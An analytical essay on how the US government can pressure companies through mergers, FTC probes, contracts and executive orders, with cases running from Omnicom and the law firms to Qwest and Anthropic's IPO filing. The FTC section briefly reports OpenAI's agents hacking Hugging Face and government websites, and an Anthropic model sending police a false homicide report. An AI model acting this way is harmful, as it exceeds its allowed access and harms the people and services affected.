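The advertising company Omnicom agreed to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. In June 2025 the FTC cleared the purchase on the condition that Omnicom not steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics, unless a client asks it to. The FTC argued that large agencies had coordinated boycotts before and would find this easier with one fewer competitor. This is a recognizable antitrust argument, since an agreement among rivals not to deal with someone can be illegal. But the order also covers what Omnicom does by itself. The FTC might have struggled to get that term from a judge, but it did not need to go to court because Omnicom wanted to close the deal.

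A political term was a documented condition of the approval, but the motive for it is disputed. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has sued the FTC, claiming that the agency retaliated against it through an investigation and the terms of the settlement. The FTC replied that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, partly because the agency had withdrawn its subpoena (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). In October the D.C. Circuit questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). Omnicom is not known to have refused any government demand.

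Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) got better terms than the Justice Department's own antitrust staff wanted to give it. The department sued in January 2025 to stop HPE from buying Juniper Networks, another maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. The department settled that summer, days before the trial. HPE had to sell a small business and license some of Juniper's software.

The antitrust division rejected HPE's earlier proposals, so the company went to the department's political leaders with the help of lobbyists close to the administration, according to *Un juge américain valide le rachat de Juniper par HPE*, an AFP report on Boursorama. The department then fired two senior antitrust officials. One of them said publicly that the settlement had "perverted justice", according to Bloomberg's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement*.

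Judge Casey Pitts of the Northern District of California reviewed the settlement under the Tunney Act, which requires a court to check that a Justice Department antitrust settlement serves the public interest. He found that HPE had failed to disclose a lobbyist's approaches to the CIA and the Pentagon, and that the department had concealed the alternatives it had considered. He approved the settlement anyway on August 12, 2026. He thought the merger might reduce competition, but the companies had already closed it. Rejecting the settlement could have left the merger in place without even the modest concessions. He also thought the department might have lost at trial, since the merged company's market share was below the 30 percent at which courts presume harm.

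The lobbying and the secrecy are documented, but nobody has proved that they produced the settlement. A cautious prosecutor could have settled for fear of losing. Nobody punished HPE, but if friends of the president can get a company an easier settlement, a company that has fallen out with him has to expect a harder one. It could hardly sue over a favor it did not receive.

Paramount's $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance needed approval from a different agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), because Paramount's CBS network owns television stations whose licenses had to be transferred. The FCC asks whether a transfer serves the "public interest", which is a much looser test than whether a merger harms competition. During the review, Trump was personally suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. In early July 2025, Paramount agreed to pay $16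 million to settle the suit, and the FCC approved the merger on July 24 by two votes to one.

Skydance promised the FCC in writing that it would appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS and would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programs. Critics alleged that the $16 million had bought the FCC's approval, which Paramount and the FCC's chairman denied. The sequence of events is suspicious, but no published evidence shows that an official demanded the money. Even without such evidence, the promise about bias shows that the government gained a say in a news organization's internal arrangements while deciding whether to approve a merger.

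The FCC has no comparable power over an AI developer that owns no broadcast licenses. The antitrust agencies would have to ask for such a term informally or include it in a settlement, as the FTC did with Omnicom. No judge has to approve a settlement that the FTC reaches through its own proceedings. An agency that closes an investigation without a settlement does not have to explain why.

State attorneys general can sue to challenge a merger even when the federal government does not. In June 2026 the Justice Department closed its investigation of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions, but about a dozen states got the deal suspended in July. They settled in September for concessions, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*. So a president can make it easier for a company to complete a large merger but cannot guarantee that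 it will.

### Whether a court will stop a retaliatory investigation

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported in 2023 that X was placing major companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit". In May 2025 the FTC demanded a long list of the group's internal documents, including financial records and sensitive journalistic material. The agency gave no reason until Media Matters sued, then said it was investigating possibly illegal advertiser boycotts, according to Sullum (2026) in *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault*.

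The FTC argued that the district court could not hear the case because the recipient of a demand had to wait until the agency asked a court to enforce it. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which took no side on whether the FTC had retaliated, pointed out that the agency might never seek enforcement, so the threat could last indefinitely (NCLA (2026)).

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan halted the investigation in August 2025, finding that "retaliatory animus" had probably motivated it (Techdirt, *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack*, 2025). She had unusually good evidence of motive. Before his appointment, Ferguson had promoted his record of standing up to "the radical left" and promised to prosecute advertiser boycotts. As chairman, he hired several outspoken critics of Media Matters for senior jobs.

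In October 2025, in the last appellate ruling in the case, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the injunction because the FTC had not shown that it was likely to win. Media Matters' president wrote in National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold* that the FTC tried to withdraw its appeal after a difficult argument in April 2026, and that Media Matters opposed the withdrawal. The two sides settled in May. Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* that the FTC withdrew the demand and promised never to send Media Matters a similar one.

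A court can therefore stop a retaliatory investigation within about three months, but the settlement kept the D.C. Circuit from making that a binding rule. A Supreme Court decision that spring, in favor of an anti-abortion pregnancy center, may help others sue before an agency tries to enforce its demand. Media Matters said the decision supported its position (Dreid 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

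The FTC may still act against an organization that has beaten it in court. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the agency sued a transgender-health nonprofit, a month after a federal court found its investigation of the group unconstitutional. An AI developer would also have a harder case than Media Matters. It sells products to consumers, so the FTC clearly has authority over it, and if its models have done something alarming, the agency can argue that it would have investigated any company whose models did the same.

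### The 2026 inquiry into AI companies

On September 30, 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The inquiry also covers METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyze safety incidents (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). It is a consumer-protection inquiry rather than a monopoly investigation.

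On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, which Axios called Anthropic's "IPO pitch day," it demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesman said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and that this inquiry could be expensive and force changes to its models.

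Officials can use an industry-wide inquiry to punish one company, either by opening it for that purpose or by opening it in good faith and then pressing that company harder than the rest. The test is whether the FTC treats companies with similar incidents alike. So far, it has sent demands of similar length on the same day to Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's term, and to OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's principle. If the FTC wanted to punish Anthropic's refusal in February, it had little reason to include OpenAI.

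The incidents also gave the FTC its own reason to investigate. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face and government websites, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. One of Anthropic's models had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. These incidents came to light after Ferguson told Congress in April that the FTC should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). They explain his change of course better than a dispute over military contracts does.

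Another possibility is that the administration wanted to punish both companies for something they had in common. AI leaders were calling for the industry to slow down, and in September Trump called warnings about AI a "HOAX". But the FTC had begun its inquiry before then, in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

On present evidence, the FTC is using this power for a stated reason other than Anthropic's refusal, but two facts leave some doubt. Ferguson, who decides whether to sue these companies, also helps run the president's AI policy as co-chair of a White House task force on AI. And the only executives publicly known to face questioning are Anthropic's. The inquiry would look much more like punishment if it emerged that OpenAI's executives had received no such demand, or that Google, Meta or xAI had concealed comparable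 incidents without hearing from the FTC.

The federal government was already demanding information from AI companies under President Biden. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to explain their investments and partnerships, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

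In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, where developers publish and download AI models, for $12.93 billion. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. This is an ordinary antitrust concern, since Nvidia sells most AI chips and could use the site to favor software that runs best on them.

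The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under Biden. Officials have asked whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and have examined a 2025 deal in which it licensed a startup's technology and hired its engineers, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Reuters found no indication that Trump was involved, and Nvidia is not known to have refused him anything. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock, so he may have a personal interest in the company's success.

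The purchase nevertheless gives officials leverage until it closes, which Nvidia expects in the first half of 2027. An official who wanted Nvidia to delay an AI developer's chips could hint that the purchase would go more smoothly if it did. Nobody is known to have done this, and the request would be odd coming from a department that is investigating whether Nvidia uses its chip supply to reward and punish customers.

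### Which companies have the most to lose

Google, Amazon and Meta were defending monopoly cases before any of them could have refused a demand about military AI. The first Trump administration sued Google over search and Meta over its acquisitions. The Biden administration sued Google over advertising technology and Amazon over its treatment of sellers. These suits therefore cannot be punishment for such a refusal, but the current administration can decide how hard to pursue them.

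| Case | What has happened | What the administration can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search | A judge found an illegal monopoly in 2024 and declined in 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser; both sides appealed | Whether to keep seeking a tougher remedy |
| Google, advertising technology | A judge found illegal monopolies in 2025, later refused a breakup and ordered changes in conduct | How strictly to police those changes |
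| Amazon | The judge scheduled the trial for February 2027 | Whether to settle, and for what |
| Meta | A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025; the FTC appealed | Whether to drop the appeal |

The court rulings have reduced this leverage. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that the judge in the advertising case only limited how Google may favor its own services. Officials can therefore no longer credibly threaten a quick breakup there. Meta has already won once, but it is also fighting the FTC over who may supervise its $5 billion privacy settlement of 2020, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported in November. If the FTC wins, it could reopen the terms without first asking a judge.

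Amazon probably has the most to lose from these cases in the next year, because its trial is still ahead and a settlement would spare it months of testimony. But good relations with the president do not guarantee a settlement. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump for one before Meta's 2025 trial, and the FTC went to trial anyway.

A company that grows by acquisition must repeatedly seek approval, and delays can hurt it each time. Anthropic has grown mostly by training its own models and renting computing power, and it faces no federal monopoly case, so its exposure to the antitrust agencies is mostly to investigations. In August, several activist groups asked the FTC to examine Anthropic's scanning and destruction of books as a possible unfair method of competition, according to MLex's *AI industry book destruction merits US FTC antitrust probe* (2026).

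Antitrust enforcers can also affect Anthropic through its investors. In its search case against Google, the Justice Department at first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025, almost a year before Anthropic's refusal.

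## Earlier disputes outside AI: law firms, Amazon and Qwest

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms only in February 2026, so its case cannot yet show how a company fares years after losing a president's favor. Disputes in other industries have run longer. President Trump penalized several law firms in 2025. Some settled and others sued, so their outcomes come closest to a comparison of yielding with refusing. Amazon claimed that Trump had caused it to lose a Pentagon cloud-computing contract in 2019. The former chief executive of Qwest, a telephone company, claimed that it lost intelligence work in 2001 after declining a surveillance request.

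### The orders against law firms

In March and April 2025, Trump signed executive orders against large law firms because of lawyers they had hired and clients they had represented. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton during her 2016 campaign, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who worked on the investigation of Russian interference in that election. Susman Godfrey had represented Dominion Voting Systems in its defamation suit against Fox News. None of these firms is known to have refused a demand until after Trump acted, when they went to court while other firms made deals.

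The orders suspended the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, barred employees from federal buildings and called for ending federal contracts, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reported.

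The disclosure rule could do the most damage, because it gave clients a reason to leave even if officials cancelled no contracts. A manufacturer that used Perkins Coie for its patents would have to tell the Pentagon, and it could avoid that by hiring another firm. Perkins Coie told the court that its 15 largest clients, which provided nearly a quarter of its revenue, all held or sought government work. It also said that clients had begun leaving within days of the order. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic's customers.

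Several firms told the courts that the orders would effectively bankrupt them, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. They had a reason to emphasize the harm, but the claim is believable. A law firm owns little besides its reputation, its clients can usually leave whenever they like, and worried partners can leave and take clients with them. An AI company's customers would probably leave more slowly, because they have often built its models into their own software.

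### The firms that settled and the firms that sued

Trump signed an order against Paul Weiss on March 14, 2025. The firm had once employed Mark Pomerantz, who later oversaw a New York investigation of Trump's finances. Within a week Trump agreed to rescind the order, and Paul Weiss promised tens of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work for causes the White House supported. Other firms then made similar promises to avoid orders of their own. At least nine firms settled, for a total of nearly $1 billion by the White House's count.

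That figure overstates what the firms gave up, because they promised lawyers' time rather than cash, and large firms already do a good deal of free work. But several of the firms also lost prominent lawyers, who said their employers had capitulated to unlawful intimidation, WHIO reported.

Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, defended the settlement in an email to colleagues. He thought the firm could probably have persuaded a judge to block the order, but that clients would still have seen the firm as unwelcome in Washington, and some had already said they could not stay. He also complained that rival firms had tried to recruit Paul Weiss's lawyers and clients when he had hoped for their support. Karp was justifying an unpopular decision, so he had reason to make fighting the order look hopeless. But Perkins Coie, which fought its order instead of settling, expressed the same fear about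 clients in court.

Perkins Coie sued five days after Trump signed the order against it, and a judge blocked most of the order the next day. The other three firms won temporary protection within a week of the orders against them. By the end of June 2025, four judges had permanently blocked the orders as unconstitutional. Some of the judges compared the campaign to McCarthyism.

It is much harder to say which group did better as a business. Some clients left Perkins Coie because Trump had attacked it, while Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which had settled, to Jenner & Block. The best-known lawyers' departures were from firms that settled. Revenue is little help because these firms are private partnerships that publish no accounts, and outside estimates cannot separate the effect of a settlement from that of a busy year for mergers.

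Even good figures would not answer the question, because the firms chose which group to join. Most of those that settled earn much of their income from mergers and other deals, which often need federal approval. The four that sued have large litigation practices, and Susman Godfrey does little else. A firm that takes on the president may impress a client looking for a trial lawyer, but a client waiting for the Justice Department to clear a merger may prefer a firm that has settled with him. Paul Weiss might therefore have done badly by suing even if Susman Godfrey did well. AI companies differ in the same way, so Anthropic's survival would not show that a company with more business before the government could have refused too.

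More than a year later, the four firms were still practicing and fighting the case. But judges intervened so quickly that none of the firms had to operate for long under an order in full force. Their experience suggests that an organization can survive a president's hostility if a court protects it almost immediately. Anthropic got that protection against some measures, but not against the Pentagon's second exclusion order or the June export order.

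The early settlements made it harder for other firms to hold out. Paul Weiss had shown officials that a threat could produce results within days, and eight more firms settled by mid-April. Each settlement also gave nervous clients another large, capable firm that was not in trouble with the White House. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon had a similar effect because it gave the government another supplier.

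The settlements helped the remaining firms in court. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block cited the Paul Weiss deal in their appeal briefs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026). If Paul Weiss's lawyers had really been a security risk, promising free legal work would not have changed that. A similar argument applies to a frontier AI company that the government calls dangerous until it signs a contract.

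The firms had support from business as well as civil liberties groups. The Washington Legal Foundation, which generally favors business interests, argued that punishing lawyers for their clients raises costs for every company that needs legal advice, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. The foundation warned that success in law would depend on "political favor rather than merit".

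### The unfinished appeal

On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the appeals court that it was dropping its appeals. The firms celebrated, and Susman Godfrey announced that it had won. Less than 24 hours later, after news reports had described the decision as a major victory for the firms, the department said it would continue the appeals, and the court allowed it.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 14. Paul Clement, representing the firms, said that lawyers cannot serve their clients properly if they fear reprisals. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, focused on security clearances. He argued that courts may not review a president's decision to revoke one, even if the reason is race, religion or the holder's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). He gained little ground in reviving the orders as a whole, according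 to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). The judges did not say when they would rule, and they appear not to have ruled by late November.

The government's strongest argument concerns security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that courts should be very reluctant to second-guess a denial. The Court did not decide whether judges may intervene when the reason for a denial is unconstitutional. The D.C. Circuit could therefore uphold the revocations while keeping the other penalties blocked.

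That result would matter to AI companies that work on classified networks, because their engineers need clearances. If the government revoked the clearances of the 50 engineers who maintain a company's models for the Pentagon, the company would still have its contract but could not perform it. If Kambli is right, the company could not challenge the revocations even with written proof that officials meant to punish it for criticizing them. Anthropic has already lost its Pentagon work, so OpenAI, Google and xAI are more exposed.

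The delay also hurts the firms commercially. Although every trial judge had rejected the orders and injunctions barred officials from enforcing them, a client choosing lawyers in the summer of 2026 for a case that might last five years had to consider that the orders could come back. The client might also worry that the administration would find some other way to act against the firm.

### Amazon and the JEDI contract

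In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It planned to choose a single company, and many people expected it to choose Amazon. Trump had often attacked Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post. Guy Snodgrass, a former Pentagon aide, later wrote that Trump had called Defense Secretary James Mattis that summer and told him to "screw Amazon" out of the chance to bid.

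The Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, claiming that pressure from the White House had cost it the work.

The Pentagon's inspector general interviewed 25 witnesses about White House influence. According to the office's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), the staff who scored the bids and made the award said that nobody had pressed them to favor or reject a company and that Trump's public remarks had not influenced them. The White House and even senior Pentagon officials did not know most of these staff members' names. Courthouse News reported that Mattis and other senior officials said they did not recall discussing the contract, Amazon or Bezos with Trump.

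The investigators could not find out what the White House had said to the Pentagon's leaders. The department's lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about such conversations, citing a privilege that protects presidential communications. The White House eventually offered to let the witnesses answer in writing, but it would not promise how many questions they could answer and wanted to review the replies first. The investigators declined because they could not have asked follow-up questions or known what was missing from the replies.

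Both sides claimed support from the report. The Department of Defense's *Statement on the DOD IG Report on JEDI Cloud Procurement* treated it as confirmation that the process had been fair. An Amazon spokesperson told The Washington Times (2020) that the White House had refused to cooperate in order to avoid a meaningful review. The interviews make it unlikely that anyone ordered the evaluators to mark Amazon down. They provide much less evidence about pressure on more senior officials, and the investigators did not examine whether Microsoft had submitted the better bid.

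Amazon made more progress by challenging how the Pentagon had evaluated the bids. In February 2020 a judge on the Court of Federal Claims stopped work on the contract because the Pentagon had probably been wrong to accept one part of Microsoft's proposal as technically feasible. Amazon did not have to prove anything about Trump to win that order. The scoring documents were in the court record, so a judge could check them for mistakes. An AI company that lost a formal competition could use the same approach, but if an agency simply let the company's contract lapse, there would be no scoring to check.

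In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of political interference. The ruling could have led to the disclosure of evidence the inspector general had been unable to get. The Pentagon had already warned Congress that it might abandon JEDI if the claim went ahead, because the litigation would take too long. It canceled the contract in July, saying its needs had changed. In December 2022 it divided a replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

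Amazon got a share of the work about three years after losing the original contract. No court decided whether Trump had interfered, and the public evidence does not show that he affected the award. If he did, the most likely reason was his anger at Bezos and Bezos's newspaper. Amazon is not known to have refused a government demand.

Anthropic had a far easier time proving motive than Amazon did, because officials had put their complaints about Anthropic on record, while Amazon had a former aide's account of a phone call that the other party did not remember. An official who wanted to punish an AI company without leaving evidence would do better letting it lose the next contract competition than calling it a national security threat.

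### Qwest and the National Security Agency

Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a large telephone company. According to EFF, he met officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, on February 27, 2001. He expected to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernize the agency's computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*, he later alleged that the agency also asked Qwest to join a program that the company's top lawyer considered illegal, and that it withdrew a $200 million contract after Qwest refused. In July the NSA named other companies for a contract he had expected Qwest to get.

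Nacchio also said that Qwest had refused a request for customers' call records in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. That refusal is better known, but it came after Qwest lost a contract in July. His claim of retaliation therefore depends on the earlier request, and the government blacked out the details of that request in the court papers.

He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges. Prosecutors said he had sold Qwest shares in 2001 knowing the company was likely to miss its revenue forecast. Nacchio wanted to show jurors classified information that he said had given him good reason to be optimistic about Qwest's prospects. Losing expected government work to retaliation would have helped explain why his optimism proved wrong. The trial judge excluded the information, and in 2007 the jury convicted him on 19 counts.

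The courts never decided whether Nacchio's account was true. In the first appeal, *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio*, Judge McConnell (2008) held that the classified information could not have cleared him even if it proved everything he said, because an executive with both good and bad secret news must disclose both or refrain from trading. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness, but the full court reversed that decision in 2009 and upheld the conviction, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2009). Nacchio had received a six-year sentence.

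Henson (2007) reported in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* that the government disputed the link between the refusal and the lost contract in a filing the court unsealed in October 2007. Nacchio's lawyers had answered it in later filings. In *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio*, a commentator at emptywheel who had read the available papers thought it unclear whether Qwest lost the business because of its refusal, but saw no dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest judged illegal.

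A detail in the defense's own papers suggests that the meeting did not end in an open threat. Nacchio was allowed to tell the jury that he had left it optimistic about revenue from the NSA, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. The agency could still have decided to punish Qwest later, or it could have preferred another bidder.

Retaliation cannot explain much of Qwest's financial trouble in any case. The company had forecast at least $21.3 billion in revenue for 2001, so a $200 million contract would have added less than 1 percent even if the agency had paid it all that year. Two Qwest analysts had warned in September 2000, five months before the meeting, that revenue might fall $900 million short.

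Of these older disputes, Qwest's most resembles Anthropic's, because Qwest objected to helping the government with surveillance. Anthropic could publish its reasons and put officials' statements before a judge, but Qwest's dispute involved classified work, and the public learned Nacchio's version years later only because he was trying to avoid prison. An AI company that refused a classified request could be unable to tell customers, investors or even most of its employees why it had lost a contract.

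By refusing, Qwest avoided the lawsuits that AT&T and Verizon faced over their alleged cooperation with the NSA's surveillance. But in 2008 Congress gave retroactive immunity to companies that had helped the government, and the courts dismissed most of the cases. Congress did nothing comparable for companies that might have lost business by refusing.

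## What refusal costs: Anthropic's accounts and its rivals' exposure

The law firms that fought Trump publish no accounts, and Qwest's dispute involved classified work, so outsiders cannot tell what either lost. Anthropic had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. On October 26, 2026, it published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before its first share offering. It filed an amended version with newer figures on November 2.

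### Revenue, cash and commitments

Anthropic earns less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from government contracts, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that much of the company's growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

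Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and it recorded the charge because the notes became more valuable as the company did.

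Anthropic also held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, out of $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

The company's obligations are larger still. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. The October version of the filing listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments over ten years. For about 80 percent of that sum, Anthropic either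 cannot cancel the contract or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), which relayed Reuters' reporting.

At its sales rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the next four quarters, slightly less than the $70 billion it has to pay for computing alone. It must therefore keep growing or spend its cash. Anthropic can easily survive without its government contracts, but because its fixed costs are so large, it would have trouble if many private customers left at once.

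### The warnings to investors

More than 90 pages of the prospectus cover risks. Shareholders may sue a company if it leaves out a risk that later comes true, so its lawyers have good reason to list remote risks as well as likely ones. Readers can therefore use Anthropic's warnings to see what could go wrong, but can infer little about how likely it is.

Anthropic's most financially important warning to investors is about customers. It said the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Many large customers have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

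Five of those customers provided 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Greek financial site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. They spent about $1.7 billion each on average. All government agencies together spent less than $332 million in that period, if their share of revenue was the same as for the full year. If an average customer among the five had left to protect its own Pentagon business, Anthropic would have lost at least five times as much revenue as it would have by losing every agency.

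Anthropic also warned that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It said officials might enforce rules against it that they did not enforce against similar rivals. The risks it listed included the Pentagon case, a possible return of the June export controls, the FTC inquiry, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. But it told investors that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and supporting political groups.

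Officials could also target Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company mentioned "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, the government approved 219 people to work for Anthropic on H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers. If all 219 still worked there, they would make up about 4 percent of its 5,300 employees, though other staff may hold different visas. The administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions. Paying it for all 219 would cost $23 million, which Anthropic earned in about three hours in the third quarter. Losing a few researchers who understand how the next model works would be much worse. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that the filing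 does not show that officials have taken any immigration or visa action against staff.

The most extreme possibility is nationalization, which Nolan listed among the political risks in the filing. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026), Keith Porcaro suggested that the prospectus might have missed a cheaper version. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Taking all of Anthropic would cost well over a trillion dollars, but two special shares control the company. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a share held by a trust lets the trust choose most of the directors. Neither share entitles its holder to any of the company's profits or assets, so a court might value them at a small fraction of the company's worth.

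Porcaro acknowledged several obstacles to a seizure. A court might hold that the president needed approval from Congress, as the Supreme Court did when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. Other shareholders would sue over the price, and engineers could leave. He thought a seizure was unlikely soon, and he noted that other AI companies with concentrated control have the same weakness. Unlike any other measure the government might use against Anthropic, a seizure would end the refusal outright, because the new owners could accept "all lawful uses".

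### What Anthropic's growth can and cannot show

Anthropic told Judge Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Yet its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, to $11.56 billion in the second. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in a February funding round, before the ban. By late May they valued it at $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

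These figures show that the ban did not cripple the company, but they do not refute its forecast, because Lin soon suspended most of the restrictions on which the forecast was based. The growth also does not show what the company would have earned without the dispute. It took in $28.5 billion in the second and third quarters together. If it would otherwise have taken in 10 percent more, the dispute cost it about $2.9 billion, which would count as "multiple billions". A loss of that size would not be apparent in the accounts of a company whose revenue had risen more than tenfold in a year.

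A shortage of computing capacity may also have hidden some losses. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments that cost much more than its multiyear deals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). A company accepts those prices when it needs more servers than it has. If a defense contractor cancelled its subscription during the spring, Anthropic could probably have sold the same capacity to another customer. The cancellation would cost Anthropic much more if it had idle servers.

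The dispute may also have brought in customers who admired the company's stand, so company-wide totals cannot isolate the damage. A better measure would be whether spending by customers that do Pentagon work grew more slowly after February than spending by similar customers that don't.

### Three estimates of the damage

If every government agency stopped buying from Anthropic and it replaced none of them, it would lose about $502 million a year, or less than three days' sales at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. This estimate assumes that fourth-quarter sales match the third quarter's, which would bring revenue for the year to about $50.2 billion, and that government agencies provide 1 percent of it, the most that is consistent with Anthropic's prospectus. The Pentagon agreement from July 2025 was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or 0.2 percent of the estimated 2026 revenue.

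The 1 percent figure may leave out some sales that depend on the government, such as Claude inside a product that Palantir or Amazon sells to an agency. Even if those sales were as large as the direct ones, the loss would be only about $1 billion. Anthropic could easily absorb that loss to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons.

Anthropic said in May that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. This is a projection that extends usage fees from the most recent 28 days over a year and adds twelve months of subscriptions. It works out to about $129 million a day, or $2.3 billion over the 18-day shutdown under the June export order. As an estimate of lost revenue, the $2.3 billion assumes that every customer stopped paying for every product and that Anthropic recovered none of the money afterwards.

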